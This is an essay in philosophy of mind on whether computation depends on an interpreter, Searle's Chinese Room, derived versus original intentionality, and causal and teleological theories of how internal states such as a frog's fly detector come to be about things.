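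Some circuits compute the same function whichever voltage counts as 1. A full adder, for example, adds three binary digits. Given two high voltages and one low, it produces a high carry digit and a low sum digit. If high is 1, this is 1 + 1 + 0 = 10 in binary. If low is 1, the same voltages mean 0 + 0 + 1 = 01, which is also correct, and the same is true of every other combination of inputs. Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge that more complex circuits have fewer consistent readings, but they insist that what a circuit computes always depends on the convention. The adder is a counterexample, at least when the only choice is which voltage counts as 1.

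### Digits without meanings

Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski defend mechanistic accounts of computation. On Piccinini's version, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to process physical states according to rules, whatever anyone takes those states to mean. Ma and Kanai (2026) explain in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that, on his view, the names "0" and "1" are arbitrary but the grouping of voltages under them is not. If later circuits respond the same way to 4.8 and 5.1 volts but differently to 0.2, the machine has two kinds of digit, and someone who grouped 4.8 with 0.2 would predict its behaviour wrongly.

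This gives the circuit a definite table in terms of its two digits, and that table can be called either AND or OR. A mechanist who takes this view has to accept that nothing computes AND rather than OR by itself. This is a small concession, because only the logical label is lost and the circuit's behaviour is as definite as before.

According to Miłkowski, a computing mechanism in an animal gets its functions from natural selection, so it doesn't need an engineer to assign them. Bishop and Nasuto reply that selection favours a mechanism for what it does but doesn't give it a unique computational description. Suppose an animal has a nerve circuit that makes it flee only when it both sees and hears something. Selection can explain why the circuit responds to the combination, but it doesn't determine whether firing counts as 1 or as 0.

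Frances Egan instead holds that a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a device computes, and that what the device's states represent in its surroundings belongs to a "gloss" that theorists add for explanatory purposes. On this view, we shouldn't expect a circuit to determine whether 1 means that a door is open or that an alarm is on. But AND and OR are different mathematical functions, so Egan still needs a mapping from voltages to truth values before she can attribute either to a circuit. In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Michael Kirchhoff accuses her of mistaking the computational model for the system it describes, which she denies.

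### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that no program could make a machine conscious, because computation depends on an interpreter. Most of his reasoning would apply equally to thought. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but states that the conclusions are his own.

He begins with the mapping f(p) = A and argues that only the physical state p is in the machine. The abstract state A is a concept, he says, and concepts exist only in organisms that have experiences, a claim he defends separately. The mapping f is an association between p and A, and it exists in such an organism's mind.

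The argument then depends on a distinction between discretisation and what Lerchner calls "alphabetization". Discretisation happens when a physical system settles into one of a few stable states, as a transistor does when it holds at 5 volts. Lerchner accepts that this is ordinary physics. Alphabetization is the further act of assigning those states to a finite set of symbols chosen in advance, such as 0 and 1. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts changes the circuit physically, but it doesn't change the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol. Lerchner infers that the computation follows the rules of whoever set up the alphabet, not the physics of the device.

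He calls this agent the "mapmaker" because the usual word, "observer", suggests someone who only looks. To show that the mapmaker is indispensable, he imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Decoded with one key, the series is a melody; with another, it is the same melody backwards; and with a third, it is a run of share prices, and nothing about the voltages makes any one of these readings the right one.

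Lerchner argues that physics gives rise to consciousness, that conscious beings then form concepts, and that only then can they set up computations. His opponents think that physics gives rise to computation, and computation to consciousness. On his account, a computation can't produce the conscious subject it depends on, however large or intricate it becomes. He doesn't restrict consciousness to living things, but he thinks an artificial system could be conscious only because of its physical constitution, never because of its program.

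If every computation needs a mapmaker, the charge of circularity rules out only that computation produced the first mind in history. Engineers already have minds, so they could set up a computation that produced a new subject without anything having to exist before itself, just as parents exist before their children. To rule that out, Lerchner needs his further claim that computational states have no effects of their own because voltages cause everything the machine does.

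### What relabelling leaves unchanged

A problem for that claim is that relabelling a gate doesn't change the gate. Whichever voltage counts as 1, raising the second input while the first is high will raise the output, and the output may start a motor. Ma and Kanai base their reply on this. They agree with Lerchner that labels are arbitrary, and that any view that locates consciousness in the labels is wrong. But they distinguish choosing a label from choosing which variables to study and at what level of detail. Unlike a label, a choice of variables can turn out to be mistaken, because it leads to predictions that an experimenter can test by changing one variable and watching the others.

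They also point out that the melody example concerns a single series of states. Like Putnam's rock, it shows that one run fits many interpretations. But a working mechanism has many possible runs, and an interpretation has to fit all of them.

Lerchner anticipates part of this reply. He argues that as soon as anyone identifies a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state", alphabetization has already taken place. Ma and Kanai answer that identifying a state by what it does is different from naming it, and the example of 4.8 volts supports them. They concede that researchers have to choose a system's boundaries, its variables and the possible interventions before its behaviour can settle any other question. But researchers who study hearts have to make the same choices, and it would be odd to infer from this that a heart pumps blood only under a description.

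Lerchner's account of the mapping also differs from that of his main opponents. Chalmers defines an abstract state as a position in a table of transitions and deliberately leaves meaning out of the definition. His example is a Turing machine (a simple theoretical machine that processes symbols) with randomly chosen rules. Its states have no sensible interpretation, but a physical device could still implement it. If that is right, A need not be anybody's concept.

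The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "computation". If a process counts as computation only when somebody has assigned symbols to it, Lerchner is right that computation needs a mapmaker. But his opponents can then say that minds depend on the causal organisation that exists before anyone assigns symbols. Ma and Kanai accept that some readers may not want to call this a computational view.

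Bishop and Nasuto grant that a mechanism's causal organisation is independent of any observer, but they think Lerchner's argument still applies to mechanistic accounts. They argue that saying two machines perform the same computation puts them in one abstract class, and that somebody has to decide which physical differences to ignore. The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver require a computational model in neuroscience to correspond to the underlying mechanism, but Bishop and Nasuto think that meeting this requirement only produces a better map of the mechanism.

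This argument proves too much, because it also applies to metabolism, which Bishop and Nasuto think consciousness depends on. "Metabolism" names a class too, so if membership of a class always required a mapmaker, nothing could have had a metabolism until somebody classified it. They say they identify each instance of consciousness with a particular physical process, rather than consciousness in general with one type of process. But they allow that different processes may qualify in different organisms, so they still need a general account of which ones do.

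Their other argument is that two systems could share a causal organisation while only one had a stake in its own survival. They say an organism has this stake because it produces its own parts, and they cite proofs by Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie that no accumulation of mechanisms amounts to a self-producing organisation. But a proof about abstract networks applies to a living cell only if the network describes the cell correctly, and they object to this kind of reliance on a model in computation. Whether a mind needs such a stake is a serious question, but it is separate from whether computation depends on an observer.

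### Brains without labels

We can relabel the states of a brain too. A neuron that fires only when two others fire together computes AND if we count firing as 1, and OR if we count silence as 1. Lerchner accepts that a nerve impulse is not a symbol by nature, and he denies that thinking is computation. Kirchhoff takes a similar view in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, where he defends computational models of the brain as good science but doubts that neural systems literally compute.

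But if brains think without built-in labels on their states, the lack of such labels can't be what prevents a machine from thinking. Lerchner also points out that a logic gate switches because its voltage crosses a threshold, not because of anything its symbols mean. A neuron likewise fires when the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold. So the difference he sees between brains and computers has to come from his view of what experience is physically made of, and the relabelling argument doesn't support that view.

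*Computation Enables Action*, a reply to Lerchner on the forum LessWrong, argues that the mapmaker must itself be part of the brain. Lerchner knows his mapmaker may sound like a little reader inside the head. He answers that it is the entire living organism, whose metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states without anyone reading them. This avoids a regress, but it means that a physical process can sort its surroundings into discrete states without an outside interpreter. He has to explain why metabolism can do this and circuits can't, and the formula f(p) = A doesn't explain it.

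He answers several other objections in the paper. To the objection that neural networks don't manipulate symbols, he replies that their vectors consist of floating-point numbers, each drawn from a finite standard set, and that an analogue chip would also need a mapmaker. Clustering programs find groups in unlabelled data, but he regards these groups as compressed statistics rather than concepts, because no experience lies behind them. He thereby concedes that the programs can do the grouping, and his objection to machines now rests on their lack of experience.

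Another objection is that consciousness might emerge from complex computation as wetness emerges from water molecules. Lerchner replies that wetness comes from the physics of water, whereas a more complex description is still a description. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a description to turn into a mind, but it doesn't answer Chalmers, who attributes the mind to the physical interactions that the description picks out.

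A state can have effects, and even a function, that nobody has named. Bishop and Nasuto themselves describe *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism with no nervous system, which becomes less likely to contract after repeated prodding. Chemical reactions in the cell alter the receptors on its surface, and they say these reactions are the learning, with no symbols or program involved. But the charge in a computer's memory cell also changes what the computer does next, whether or not anyone calls it a 1.

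What people say a machine is doing can still depend on how they use it. Bishop imagines a chess program wired to a strip of coloured lamps in an art installation, with one lamp for each square of the board. The program goes through the same transitions as in a game. Whether one of its states stands for a knight or for a blue lamp depends on what people connect it to and use it for.

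## Is a machine's meaning only borrowed from its users?

A machine's symbols might mean something only because people read meaning into them, as they do with the marks on a blueprint, even if the machine runs a particular program regardless of what anyone says about it. Searle thinks the symbols in every computer get their meaning this way. He tried to show this with his Chinese Room, which puts a person in the computer's place.

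### The man in the room

In 1980 Searle wrote about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people say no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that such a program literally understands the story and explains how people understand it. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

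He then imagines doing the program's work by hand. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes and passing certain symbols back. They call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the English rules a program, but he doesn't know this. Eventually his replies are as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those in the ordinary way.

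From outside, Searle's answers about the English and Chinese stories look equally good, but he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese ones. He concludes that a computer running the program understands nothing either, since it has nothing that he lacks. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, as his own French is better than his German, but says the computer's understanding is zero.

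### Which premise carries the weight?

By 1984, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle had put the argument in the general form that Chalmers answers: programs are purely syntactic, minds have contents, and syntax is not sufficient for semantics, so programs are not sufficient for minds. The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which the Chinese Room is meant to support. Searle needs that premise to mean that a physical system can't come to have states with content by running a program. This is a stronger claim than the hardly controversial one that rules for combining symbols don't settle what the symbols stand for. A logician who invents a formal language, for example, has to specify the two separately.

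Even if a program's syntax isn't sufficient for meaning, it doesn't follow that running the program isn't sufficient. Chalmers showed this with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle could answer that a cake gets its crumbliness from flour and butter, and that anyone who followed the recipe with wet clay would get no cake. That is roughly his view of brains and computers, but the distinction between syntax and semantics doesn't establish that a mind requires particular ingredients. The Chinese room thought experiment has to establish that, because in the room somebody actually carries out the program.

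### The man who memorises the rules

According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a larger system that does. That system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers by having the man memorise everything and do all the calculations in his head. The man can then work outdoors, with no part of the system outside him, and he still doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle infers that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, because it is now just a part of the man.

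This inference is weak, because a part of someone can do things that the person can't. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball, where modules in our brains solve equations that few fielders could solve on paper. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block think a man who memorised the program would be more like two people in one head. Cole points out that a program able to pass for a Chinese speaker must answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", and the answers wouldn't be true of Searle or express his beliefs. So if running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that person isn't Searle, and asking Searle would tell us nothing about them.

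Searle considered the idea that the man contains two subsystems. He said that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". This accurately describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols. But the dispute is over whether anything else in him knows more, and Searle can't settle it by describing the Chinese subsystem as if it were the man.

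Searle's argument is stronger when he asks for a positive reason to think the system understands. The only one he sees is that it gives the right answers, and he built the example to question whether right answers are enough. The systems reply shows that his conclusion doesn't follow from the man's ignorance, but the conclusion could still be true.

We also shouldn't be too confident about what would happen if a man memorised such a program. A language model with 100 billion weights typically uses each weight about once per token. A man who did one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need more than 3,000 years to produce the first token. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too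 slowly to be visible. The comparison gives a reason to distrust the impression that the room obviously doesn't understand Chinese, though it doesn't show that the room does.

### Pipes in place of neurons

Another group of critics proposed a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker while she reads the stories and answers the questions. Searle found this an odd suggestion from supporters of strong AI, who had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He replaced the computer with a network of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to open, and the correct Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce the pattern of the firings but not the brain's causal power to produce intentional states.

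In the original example, Searle could report that he himself understood nothing. Nobody can make that report for the pipes, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this version depends on an intuition that waterworks don't understand things. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz had a similar intuition three centuries ago. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, and said a visitor walking inside would find only parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would find much the same, with chemical signals instead of cogs.

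Searle believes that brains understand, so he can't rely on that intuition alone and has to say what brains have that pipes lack. His answer is the brain's "causal powers", and he leaves empirical research to find out what else has them. This is a reasonable position for now, but until someone identifies those powers, we have no independent way to check that the pipes lack them.

### How do we know that anyone understands?

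A third reply is that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so we should accept the same evidence from a computer. Searle answers briefly that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He argues that what we attribute can't be just a computational process with the right output, because that can exist without any understanding.

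Searle is right to separate evidence of understanding from understanding itself. But his last claim is the conclusion of the Chinese Room argument, so his answer will satisfy only those who already accept that argument. His concession about robots has the same problem. He agrees that we would find it irresistible to credit intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person. He says we would stop once we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour, but someone who thinks programs can produce understanding would have no reason to stop.

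Critics add that if real understanding made no difference to behaviour, natural selection could not have favoured the creatures that had it. Searle could answer that understanding might be how animal brains produce intelligent behaviour, even if a machine could produce the same behaviour in another way. But he would then have to show that the machine's method does not amount to understanding, and all three replies lead to the question of whether it does.

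### Original and derived intentionality

Derived intentionality, unlike original intentionality, depends on someone interpreting a state or using it in a certain way. A 4 cm line on a plan stands for a 2 m wall because architects and builders read it under a shared convention. If one builder mistakes it for a drainpipe, it still stands for a wall, because the convention belongs to the whole profession. Without any such convention, the line wouldn't stand for anything. A builder's own belief that the wall is 2 m long, by contrast, doesn't seem to need anyone to interpret it.

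Searle argues that a computer's states have only borrowed meaning. Whatever intentionality they seem to have, he writes, is "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who use them". He thinks we speak loosely when we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, because we are extending our own purposes to our tools. His Chinese room thought experiment is meant to confirm this. The Chinese symbols mean something to the people outside the room, but the man inside only matches their shapes.

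The argument's premises are that a computer's states have content only because people give it to them, and that understanding requires content of another kind. To show that the content of a computer's states is derived, Searle has to rule out any source of it other than people. People do assign meanings to these states, but that doesn't show that the states have no content of their own. A neurologist can label a pattern of activity in a patient's brain "sees a face", and this doesn't make the patient's experience a matter of interpretation. Some philosophers think that a causal connection can also give a state content. On their view, a photograph of Alan Turing is a photograph of him even if everyone who sees it takes it for someone else.

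Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies the distinction to language models. If a thermometer shows 22°C in a colder room, we say it is malfunctioning, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake. Keshet places language models with the thermometer because developers train them to reproduce statistical regularities in text, and the training objective doesn't refer to meaning or truth. However, a thermometer's makers decide what its display stands for, and nobody makes that decision for the internal states of a trained network. Keshet therefore needs a separate argument that nothing else gives those states content, and draws it from Searle and from Harnad's work on how symbols get their meaning.

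### Haugeland's semantic engine

The philosopher John Haugeland started from the same facts about computers but reached a more hopeful view. In *Semantic Engines* (1981), he describes a computer as an automatic formal system. A formal system is like a game, defined by its pieces, starting position and permitted moves. One of his examples is peg solitaire, in which a player jumps pegs over one another on a board with 33 holes until a single peg remains in the centre. The same game can be played with 33 labelled dominoes and two baskets, because every jump corresponds to moving three dominoes, each to the other basket. Nothing outside the game affects which moves are legal, and the pegs don't stand for anything.

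Algebra is formal in the same sense, but we can interpret its symbols so that they are about something. Haugeland's motto was that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. Suppose a row of strokes stands for a number. Someone writes three strokes, a plus sign and two strokes, then rubs out the plus sign and closes the gap, leaving five strokes, the sum of 3 and 2. She can follow this procedure without knowing that the strokes stand for anything, and she will always get the right sum. More generally, if a system starts from true statements and its rules never lead from truth to falsehood, a device that obeys the rules will produce only truths. Lecture notes from NPTEL, an Indian online teaching programme, describe the linguistic equivalent, a device that handles sentences by shape alone but does with them what a speaker who knew their meanings would do.

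Haugeland's semantic engine shows how thoughts could follow one another sensibly without a little person in the head to grasp what they mean. Such a person had seemed necessary, but their own thinking would also have needed explaining. But the motto applies only to a system that already has an interpretation. Suppose a row of n strokes stands for 2ⁿ, and the sign means "times". Rubbing out the sign now turns 8 × 4 into 32, which is also correct. The rule works for both addition and multiplication, so it doesn't determine which of them the strokes are about. Searle could accept everything Haugeland says here and add that people choose the interpretation.

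Rapaport tries to locate the interpretation of symbols inside the system rather than in its users. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, he describes semantics as understanding one domain in terms of another that we already understand. To avoid an endless regress, he argues, we must understand some domain in terms of itself, through the relations among its own symbols, and he calls this understanding syntactic. These relations might well explain how someone grasps a word's place in a language, but they leave unclear why a network of symbols would be about hamburgers rather than something else with the same structure.

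Haugeland himself later asked for more than correct syntax. In 2002, he argued that a computer's data can be about external objects if we consider a wider system including the devices that connect it to them. He also held that genuine intelligence presupposes "the capacity for a kind of commitment in how one lives". Haugeland thinks that genuine meaning requires commitment, whereas Keshet thinks that commitment requires original intentionality. Neither claim depends on who built the machine, and if both are right, a machine would have to acquire meaning and commitment together.

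### A coin machine in Panama

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. His *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) begins with the part of a soft-drink machine that tests coins, which he calls a "two-bitser", after the slang for a quarter. When someone inserts an American quarter, the device goes into a state he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Sometimes it also goes into Q for a metal slug. We call this a mistake because the machine's makers and owners want it to detect quarters. If we ignored what they want, we could just as well say that the device detects quarters or slugs of that kind, and that it worked perfectly.

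Suppose the owners ship the device to Panama. It accepts Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 because they have the same weight, size and material as American quarters. Nothing inside the device has changed, but the state that used to mean "US quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and an American quarter now counts as a slug. Dennett asks when the meaning changed. He says that if the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchisee chose the device because it could detect quarter-balboas, it was already correct the first time it accepted one. If it reached Panama by accident, that first state meant nothing, although someone might soon find a use for the device. Adding a counter that records ten years of American coins wouldn't help us find a hidden fact about what the state really means.

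Searle would accept this, since the device is an artefact and we assign its meanings. The dispute starts when Dennett applies the same reasoning to people. He imagines a man called Jones, who is unknowingly moved to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. Jones sees one. Most defenders of original intentionality say there is a fact about whether he is wrongly thinking "horse" or rightly thinking "schmorse". Dennett says there need be no such fact, just as there is no fact about what the coin machine's states mean beyond what the machine is for.

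### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett's other case is meant to make this easier to believe. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You can't count on your descendants to look after you for 400 years. You could put the capsule in a fixed building with a good energy supply, but someone may run a motorway through it. So you build a giant robot to carry you. It has to find energy, recognise danger and move away from it, and it may have to compete or form alliances with other robots protecting other sleepers.

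You'll be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. It can learn from its errors, set itself projects that last a century, and report on its own internal states. Some of its projects may be bad for you, and another robot might persuade it to stop protecting you. Yet if an artefact can have only derived intentionality, all this planning and recognising is borrowed from your wish to survive.

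Dennett then applies the same reasoning to humans. The biologist Richard Dawkins described animals as "survival machines" that natural selection has built to preserve their genes. We look after our genes much as the robot looks after the sleeper, and like the robot, we can adopt goals that don't serve them. So if the robot's intentionality is derived because the robot exists to serve something else, ours is derived too, and Dennett accepts this. In his view, no state has meaning apart from the functions and purposes that make sense of it. When two accounts of a state's function fit equally well, he thinks there is no further fact about what it means.

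### Natural selection doesn't read anything

An obvious answer is that natural selection has no purposes for us to borrow. An architect thinks of a wall and draws a line to stand for it, but selection doesn't think of anything. Genes don't want to survive, and nobody interprets our beliefs on their behalf. Dennett sees the difficulty and asks how literal meaning could depend on something that is only metaphorically a designer. He replies that selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another without representing the reason. Hearts spread because they pump blood, for instance, and the sound they make had nothing to do with it. (Some theories of content take such selected functions as their starting point.)

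I think the answer succeeds against the claim that human intentionality is derived, if "derived" keeps its original meaning. Dennett uses the word for two relations. A thing can owe its existence and abilities to an earlier process, and it can owe its content to someone's interpretation. Our minds stand only in the first relation to natural selection, because selection doesn't interpret anything.

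But the same distinction weakens the case against machines. The robot owes its existence to the sleeper, but it doesn't follow that its states get their content from him. He is unconscious for centuries and never reads them, and many of them concern situations he didn't foresee. If a couple had a child so that someone would take over the farm, their plan wouldn't determine what the child thinks about. Even Fred Dretske, a philosopher who sided with Searle about the computers of his day, told Dennett that an artefact could in principle acquire original intentionality by learning from its surroundings, though it couldn't have it when first built.

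It is plausible that the coin machine's states mean only what its owners use them for, and much less plausible that the robot's states do. Having a designer can't explain this difference, because both machines have one. A language model's output is English text, which has meaning because of how English speakers use the words, and it would have that meaning even if nothing in the model meant anything. This explanation doesn't apply to the model's internal states, because its developers didn't assign them meanings and its users never see them. Those states may still have no content of their own, but the fact that the model has a designer doesn't settle whether they do.

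## What could make an internal state be about something in the world?

Cells in a frog's visual system fire when something small and dark moves past, and their firing makes the frog shoot out its tongue. Nobody agreed that this firing should stand for a fly, and developers don't assign meanings to the internal states of a trained network. If any of these states are about something, a fact other than somebody's interpretation must make them so. Philosophers have looked for that fact in the causes of the state, the history of the system that contains it, and structure that the system shares with its surroundings. They try to describe the fact without mentioning meaning or belief, because those are what they want to explain. Some other philosophers look to conscious experience instead.

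The theories can be compared using one imaginary detector, either in a frog or in a robot frog whose builders trained a small network to do the same job. The detector fires for 95% of the flies that pass in front of it and for 5% of the small lead pellets that an experimenter flicks past. For now, nothing else sets it off.

### How strongly does firing indicate a fly?

An internal state might be about something because that thing caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the modern discussion of this idea to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, who considered a photograph of one of two identical twins. The photograph looks equally like both women, but it is a picture of Judy and not of Trudy because Judy was in front of the camera. Similarly, the rings in a tree stump indicate the tree's age because each year's growth produced one ring.

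Fred Dretske made this idea more exact in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), using conditional probability. If F flies and L pellets pass the detector, the probability of a fly given that the detector has fired is

P(fly | firing) = 0.95F / (0.95F + 0.05L).

When flies and pellets are equally common, the probability that a fly caused the detector to fire is 0.95. If pellets are twenty times as common, so that 100 flies and 2,000 pellets go past, the detector fires for 95 flies and 100 pellets. The probability of a fly then falls to 95/195, or about 0.49. Nothing inside the detector has changed, but its firing is now slightly more likely to come from a pellet.

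Dretske's standard was stricter than either figure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), he held that a signal indicates a state of affairs only if the probability of that state of affairs, given the signal, is one, assuming certain background conditions. One reason for requiring a probability of one is that information should survive a chain of messages. If 0.95 were enough for each link, the probability could fall below one half after fourteen links, since 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49.

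By this standard, the firing in both settings indicates only that there is a fly or a pellet. Dretske could add the absence of pellets to the background conditions, but he would then need a reason to treat flies rather than pellets as the normal case, and he can't get one from the probabilities.

### The disjunction problem

A representation has to be capable of being wrong, but indication in Dretske's sense can't be. If smoke indicates fire, there is a fire. If the firing of the frog's detector represents whatever it guarantees, its content is "fly or pellet", and a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. If a drifting seed later sets off the detector, the content becomes "fly, pellet or seed". Every apparent error is absorbed into the content in this way, so the detector can never be wrong. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984.

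Accepting a probability lower than one doesn't help, because "fly or pellet" is always at least as probable as "fly". The most probable cause may even be inside the animal. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that a neural state usually correlates most strongly with other neural states, such as the activity in the eye just before it. A theory therefore has to explain why the firing is about a fly some distance away and not about the light that the fly reflects into the eye, which philosophers call the distality problem. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examine eight basic theories that rely on probabilities alone, along with 240 hybrids of them, and call solving both problems at once "the hard problem" for such theories.

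Dretske's own solution in 1981 was that a learning period fixes the content. If the engineers train the robot in a box that contains only flies and then release it, the content comes from what set off the detector in the box, so firing at a pellet afterwards is an error. Fodor replied that a pellet would also have set off the detector if one had entered the box during training, so the robot might equally have learned to detect flies-or-pellets. The engineers can say that they meant it to learn about flies, but that makes the content depend on their intentions, and a theory of original intentionality can't rely on those.

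Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) uses the proportion of flies that produce a firing, rather than the proportion of firings that come from flies. Flies produce a firing 95% of the time and pellets 5%, so the firing is about flies, and the number of pellets no longer matters. But Rupert applies the theory only to natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances, and that restriction is largely what excludes contents like "fly or pellet". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a possible counterexample. A child who has rarely seen a pig may think of one more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a real pig. If questions count as a natural kind, the theory implies that the child's thought is about the question.

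### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor proposed that a state is about the cause that its other causes depend on to produce it. Someone who glimpses a fox in poor light may think "dog", but only because dogs produce that thought and the fox looks like a dog. Dogs would still produce the thought if foxes didn't, as when a person learns to tell the two apart.

Fodor's theory sets three conditions for the detector's firing to be about flies. First, it must be a law that flies cause firing. Second, if anything else causes firing, such as pellets, that link must depend on the law about flies, and the law about flies must not depend on that link. Third, the dependence must hold now, not just in the past. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dog, which salivates at a bell only because food once accompanied it. Salivation isn't a thought about food, and the condition excludes it because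 the dependence lies in how the dog learned the response.

These conditions fit a person who mistakes foxes for dogs better than they fit a frog. If all flies turned white, they would stop setting off the frog's detector, but dark pellets would still set it off. The link from pellets therefore doesn't depend on the link from flies. Both depend on the detector's response to small dark shapes. The theory then seems to imply that the firing is about such shapes, or even about the pattern they cast on the retina, which brings back the distality problem.

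The main difficulty is explaining why the dependence should hold at all. A cell's firing is a chemical and electrical event, and an electrode could produce it even if no fly ever had. In the human case, an obvious explanation is that the state means "dog" and that people mistake foxes for dogs, but this takes the meaning for granted. Fodor needs a mechanism that produces the dependence without relying on meaning, and his critics doubt that he has one. He may well have described a pattern that states with content tend to show, without finding what gives them their content.

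### What the detector is for

Teleosemantic theories start from biological functions. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the usual definition, on which a trait's function is the effect that explains why natural selection favoured traits of that type in the recent past. The function of salivary glands is to secrete saliva because secreting it benefited the animals that had them. A gland can still have this function when disease has stopped it from working. Similarly, a detector whose function is to respond to flies can still fire at a pellet, which would be a mistake.

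Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of the approach, points out that a function doesn't require reliability. The detector only has to be right often enough for selection to preserve it. Suppose that a fly gives the frog ten units of energy and a snap uses one. The frog gains energy on average as long as more than one firing in ten comes from a fly. With the detector's error rates, that holds until pellets are 171 times as common as flies. A firing fails Dretske's test whether the probability that it came from a fly is 0.95 or 0.49, but on Millikan's theory it can have the same content in both settings.

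A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. Some slaps are false alarms, but the signal doesn't have to be accurate every time to be useful. On Millikan's theory, even a false alarm means "danger here, now", because diving in response to a slap helped earlier beavers only when there really was danger.

Most defenders of teleosemantics accept that individual learning, as well as selection over generations, can give a state a function. Learning preserves some connections in a brain because of their results. If the robot frog's builders simply declare that a component is for detecting flies, its function depends on their intentions. But if training preserved the network's weights because they led to catching flies, the process looks more like learning, although the builders still decided what to reward.

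### Fly, food or small dark thing?

Defenders of teleosemantics disagree about what the frog's detector represents. Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal. The frog's snapping mechanism survived because it fed frogs, which it did only when the detector fired in the presence of food, so she takes the content to be "food here, now". Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the signal. The frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection couldn't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had, so she takes the content to be "something small, dark and moving". Manolo Martínez defends "fly", because belonging to a natural kind explains why being small, dark, mobile and nutritious so often go together.

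The choice determines which firings are mistakes. This table shows the results if other objects could also set off the detector:

| What sets it off | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small edible beetle | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| A lead pellet in flight | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

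On Neander's view, a frog that swallows a pellet is unlucky but perceives the pellet correctly. Her view still allows for real errors, such as when frogs with damage to a brain region called the thalamus try to catch hands and even their own limbs. She also argues that her view fits the science of vision, which explains how animals detect surface features before they respond to anything deeper.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu makes Millikan's answer look strange. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state represents a place free of snorf. Yet a kimu would happily walk up to a red flag in a crowd of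 snorf, and may never have seen a snorf. Millikan accepts the result and replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not recognise anything as food, because being nutritious is invisible.

Neander has a harder time explaining why the content isn't the light on the frog's retina, since the eye responds to that too. She answers that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. Dretske had raised the same problem with ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets pull them down towards the low-oxygen mud where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up to their deaths. In that case the magnets misrepresent the conditions if they stand for a lack of oxygen, but not if they stand for the direction of the local magnetic field.

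Some philosophers think the question about the frog has no exact answer and doesn't need one. Dennett takes this view, as he did when he denied that the coin machine's states have hidden meanings. That seems acceptable for a frog, because nothing in its behaviour shows that it distinguishes flies from other small dark food. It would be much less acceptable for a person, who can wonder whether the thing on the table is a fly or a raisin and then check.

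### The duplicate with no history

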